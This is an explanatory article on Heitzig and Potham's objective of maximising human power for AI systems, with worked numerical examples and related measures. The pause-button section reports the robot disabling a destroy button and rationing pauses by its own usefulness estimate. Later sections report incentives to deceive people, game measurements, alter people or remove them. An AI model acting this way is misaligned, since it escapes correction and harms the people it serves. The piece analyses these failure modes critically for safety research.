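Someone who can reach either of two goals with certainty has log₂(1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Someone who has a 50% chance with each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. If the probabilities weren't squared, both would have 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham square them to give the robot a reason to make people's options reliable. The general formula allows any exponent ζ above 1, and they use 2.

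They abandon channel capacity because it involves no goals, so it can't separate useful options from useless ones, such as the irrelevant switches in the example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues. It is also hard to compute and doesn't account for human error.

The two measures are still related. Heitzig and Potham prove that power is at least as high as empowerment for a single decision by someone who makes no mistakes, if every outcome counts as a goal and the formula has no square.

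### Mistakes, habits and social norms

To estimate V(g), the robot needs a model of how people behave. Heitzig and Potham assume that a person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ). Here Q is how good the action seems for the goal, and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0, the person acts at random, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain.

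Because of this model, the robot would not offer people as many options as it can. Suppose it can offer any number of buttons, each of which achieves a different goal. A person with β = 2 finds the right button 60% of the time among six, but only 28% of the time among 20. Six buttons give this person about 1.1 bits of power and 20 give 0.65. In general, the best number is roughly

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

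or about 6 for β = 2 and 19 for β = 3. A robot that maximised channel capacity would keep adding buttons.

Social norms enter the model through people's habits and what they expect of each other. If drivers expect everyone to keep right, a robot that drove on the left would cause collisions, which reduce people's power. The robot therefore has a reason to follow norms that help people achieve their goals.

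People's power also depends on what they expect of the robot. Heitzig and Potham assume that people prepare for the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out. They chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic. Suppose a person has two buttons and wants the robot to do either task A or task B. If the robot commits to doing A for one button and B for the other, a rational person can get either task, which gives them 1 bit of power. If the robot plans to respond this way but doesn't label the buttons, the person can only guess, so each task has a 50% chance and power is log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. Simply doing task A gives 0 bits. The robot therefore does best to label the buttons.

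### A two-person example

The next step is to combine everyone's power into one score. Let X = 2^W, which is the number of goals that a person can reach, with unreliable goals counting for less. With the settings that Heitzig and Potham use in their experiment, the score at any moment is

U = −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + …)^1.1

with one term for each person. The score is always negative, and closer to zero is better. The table applies the formula to two people, Ana and Ben.

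| Goals Ana can reach | Goals Ben can reach | Total bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 4 | −0.60 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | −0.47 |
| 16 | 2 | 5 | −0.53 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | −0.34 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10 | −1.00 |

If Ana can reach eight goals and Ben two, doubling Ben's number raises the score far more than doubling Ana's. An equal split scores higher than an unequal one with the same total. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives the lowest score to the last row, in which Ana has enormous power and Ben has no choice. An assistant that added up bits, like the one in the bystander experiment, would prefer that row.

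The formula also protects Ben from being left with only one goal he can reach. As long as both people can reach at least two goals, the score is −1 or better. Once Ben can reach only one, the score is below −1 however much power Ana has, so no gain for Ana can make up for his loss.

This protection fails if enough other people gain. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara can each reach two goals, which gives a score of −1.56. If Ben can then reach only one goal, and so has no choice, while Ana and Cara can each reach eight, the score rises to −1.28, so the robot would prefer this outcome.

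Designers can strengthen the protection by raising each X to the power −ξ instead of −1. In their 2026 successor to this paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone starts with 1 bit, one person's bit is safe from any gains by k others when

ξ ≥ log₂(k + 1)

With 8 billion others, ξ has to be about 33. One person with two goals would then count about as much as 8 billion people with four goals each, so the robot would give almost all the weight to the least powerful. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that this much aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone has some minimal rights.

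### Power over time and soft maximisation

The robot adds up the scores for all future steps, with later steps counting slightly less. The exponent of 1.1 makes the robot avoid periods in which everyone has little power at once. Suppose Ana has 1 bit today and 2 tomorrow, while Ben has 2 today and 1 tomorrow. The scores for the two days add up to −1.457 before discounting. If both instead have 1 bit today and 2 tomorrow, the total is −1.467, which is slightly worse. With an exponent of 1, the two plans would score the same.

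The robot doesn't always choose the action with the best expected total. It picks each action with a probability proportional to

(−Q)^(−5)

where Q is the expected long-term score. If one action has a Q of −1 and another has a Q of −2, it chooses the better one 97% of the time. If the scores are −1 and −1.1, it does so only 62% of the time. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They expect that their measure misses some aspects of power, and that a robot which maximised it completely might drive those aspects to harmful extremes. Softness has its own cost, since the robot would still take the much worse action 3% of the time.

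### Testing the objective and correcting it

Heitzig and Potham tested the objective in a small grid with one robot and one simulated person, whose goal was behind a locked door. The robot didn't know the goal and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from the objective alone. But with only one person, the experiment could not test how the robot would divide power among several people.

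They derived most of the other behaviours mathematically from toy examples. If each unit of money or another resource adds a fixed number of bits to a person's power, the robot divides the resource equally. It would concentrate the resource on one person only if each extra unit added much more power than the last. It would give people the means to harm themselves only if it expected that they most probably wouldn't. If the robot knows how often people make mistakes, this partly answers the objection to Cannell's proposal, which was that people don't want to be able to destroy the sun with a typo.

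The 2026 paper corrects one of these results. Suppose a person orders the robot to do A or B but makes a mistake 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham calculated that the robot would ask for confirmation twice before acting, but they had not counted the delay caused by the first round of questions. With that delay included, the expected value of success is 0.891 if the robot never asks, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks only once.

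*A Fair Objective* also derives the formulas from explicit conditions. For example, adding an unreachable goal to the list must not change a person's power, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must improve the overall score. This makes it easier to see what someone who rejects the formulas would have to dispute. The paper also drops the assumption that people always expect the worst of the robot. The robot still has a reason to make commitments as long as people think it might take any action it hasn't ruled out.

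### Who controls the pause button

The most worrying result comes from *A Fair Objective*, in which the robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each working button adds to the person's power by giving them another choice, but a paused robot can't help, and a destroyed one can never help again. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working.

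In one numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. Having a working pause button adds 1 bit, while being paused removes 10. The robot disables the destroy button if the person would probably use it. It leaves the pause button working only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. The more useful the robot believes it is, the less freely it allows people to pause it.

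Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot refuses a pause only when refusing increases people's overall power, so it isn't clear that the behaviour is undesirable. But the robot judges this using its own estimate of how much it helps, and people most need a pause button when that estimate is wrong.

The robot might also deceive people about each other. If everyone would be worse off knowing how others were likely to behave, the robot could gain by giving them false expectations. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others and what the robot predicts. The penalty would discourage this deception, but designers would have to weigh it against power.

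### What a person's actions reveal about their goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, call the new measure individual power. They relate it to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens.

They prove that

minimum set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

If people usually get what they pursue, an observer can usually infer what they wanted from what they got. High individual power therefore guarantees a minimum level of goal revelation. Goal revelation can't exceed empowerment, because a person's goal affects the world only through their actions.

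Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals and reaches it 90% of the time. An observer who guesses the goal from the result is wrong at most 10% of the time, which leaves at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Goal revelation is therefore at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If failure looks the same for both goals, goal revelation is 0.9 bits, because the observer learns the goal in nine cases out of ten and learns nothing in the tenth. Empowerment must then be at least 0.9 bits too.

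The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, because an assistant can increase empowerment or goal revelation without helping anyone reach a goal, as the irrelevant switches and the rewired interface showed. An increase in individual power, however, means the person is more able to reach goals on the list.

In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' random simulations, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits, and the minimum guaranteed by individual power averaged 0.274 bits. Each environment had 50 states. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 58% of environments, and the state with the most goal revelation also had the highest guaranteed minimum in 42%. Random choice would match 2% of the time. An assistant that used one measure in place of another would still often pick a different state. The measures would probably agree even less in a world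 full of irrelevant options.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show how a company could use records of real interactions to check how much goal revelation its users retain. The company would need to know how often users achieved what they wanted (p) and how often an interaction would satisfy a randomly chosen goal (q). Goal revelation is then at least

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

if all the goals considered are equally likely. With four goals, a success rate of 90% and a chance rate of 25%, the result is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. But a success rate of zero also gives a positive result, 0.42 bits, so the company would have to look at the success rate as well. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training an AI on this number, because the system would then have a reason to corrupt the measurement.

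### Which goals count

Heitzig and Potham's measure depends on a good list of goals. Like empowerment, it gives a higher score to the choice between 1,024 places for a pen than to the choice of whether to call an ambulance, if the list treats each position of the pen as a separate goal. *A Fair Objective* acknowledges that some goals may come in many more variations than others, which leaves room for error and manipulation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could exploit the choice of list.

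One proposed solution is to list every state in the robot's model of the world as a possible goal. Nobody could then add goals to favour a particular result, but someone still has to decide how finely the model divides up the world. A model with 1,024 states for the pen and one for the ambulance would recreate the problem. Another option is to give more weight to goals that people seem to have. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a middle way between empowering people and inferring what they want, and it would bring back some of the guesswork that they hoped to avoid.

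The objective also relies on the robot's model of the world and of the people in it. Heitzig and Potham worry that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading the robot into "wishful thinking". For example, a robot that overestimated people's rationality would give them too many options and too many dangerous ones, while calculating that their power was increasing. An empowerment-seeker makes a similar error when it mistakes control over a picture for control over a room. The problem is harder when the robot's predictions affect the behaviour it is trying to predict. For this case, Heitzig and Potham point to methods that ask a model what would happen under different conditions.

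### Changing people, or their number

The robot gains little by changing or protecting the goals people already have, because every goal on the list counts equally whether or not anyone has it. It does gain by making people better at pursuing whatever goals they might have. Heitzig and Potham expect it to do this by sharing information, teaching skills and settling conflicts fairly. But the formula measures only the result, so giving people a drug that made them more single-minded could earn the robot the same reward as educating them.

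The number of people also affects the score. If Ana and Ben can each reach four goals, the score is −0.47. Adding Cara, who can also reach four, lowers it to −0.73, although nobody has lost any power. Every extra person with limited power lowers the score, so the robot has a reason to prevent births. Removing a person can raise the score, and removing the person with the least power raises it most. In the first row of the two-person table, leaving Ben out would raise the score from −0.60 to −0.10.

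If the designer kept counting Ben after his death as a person with no options, his death would lower the score to about −1.14, and the robot would no longer gain from it. This fix wouldn't remove the incentive to prevent births, because people who never existed wouldn't be counted. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population size and about who counts as human will arise on a large scale. They say that other approaches to alignment face the same questions, but a designer can't define an objective that adds up power across people without answering them.

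Nobody has yet tested the objective with real people or in a large environment. Even in simulation, Heitzig and Potham were unsure in 2025 whether their learning method would always settle on a stable policy in more complicated worlds. Their 2026 paper contains proofs and toy examples, and they plan to develop faster calculation methods next. They also call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.
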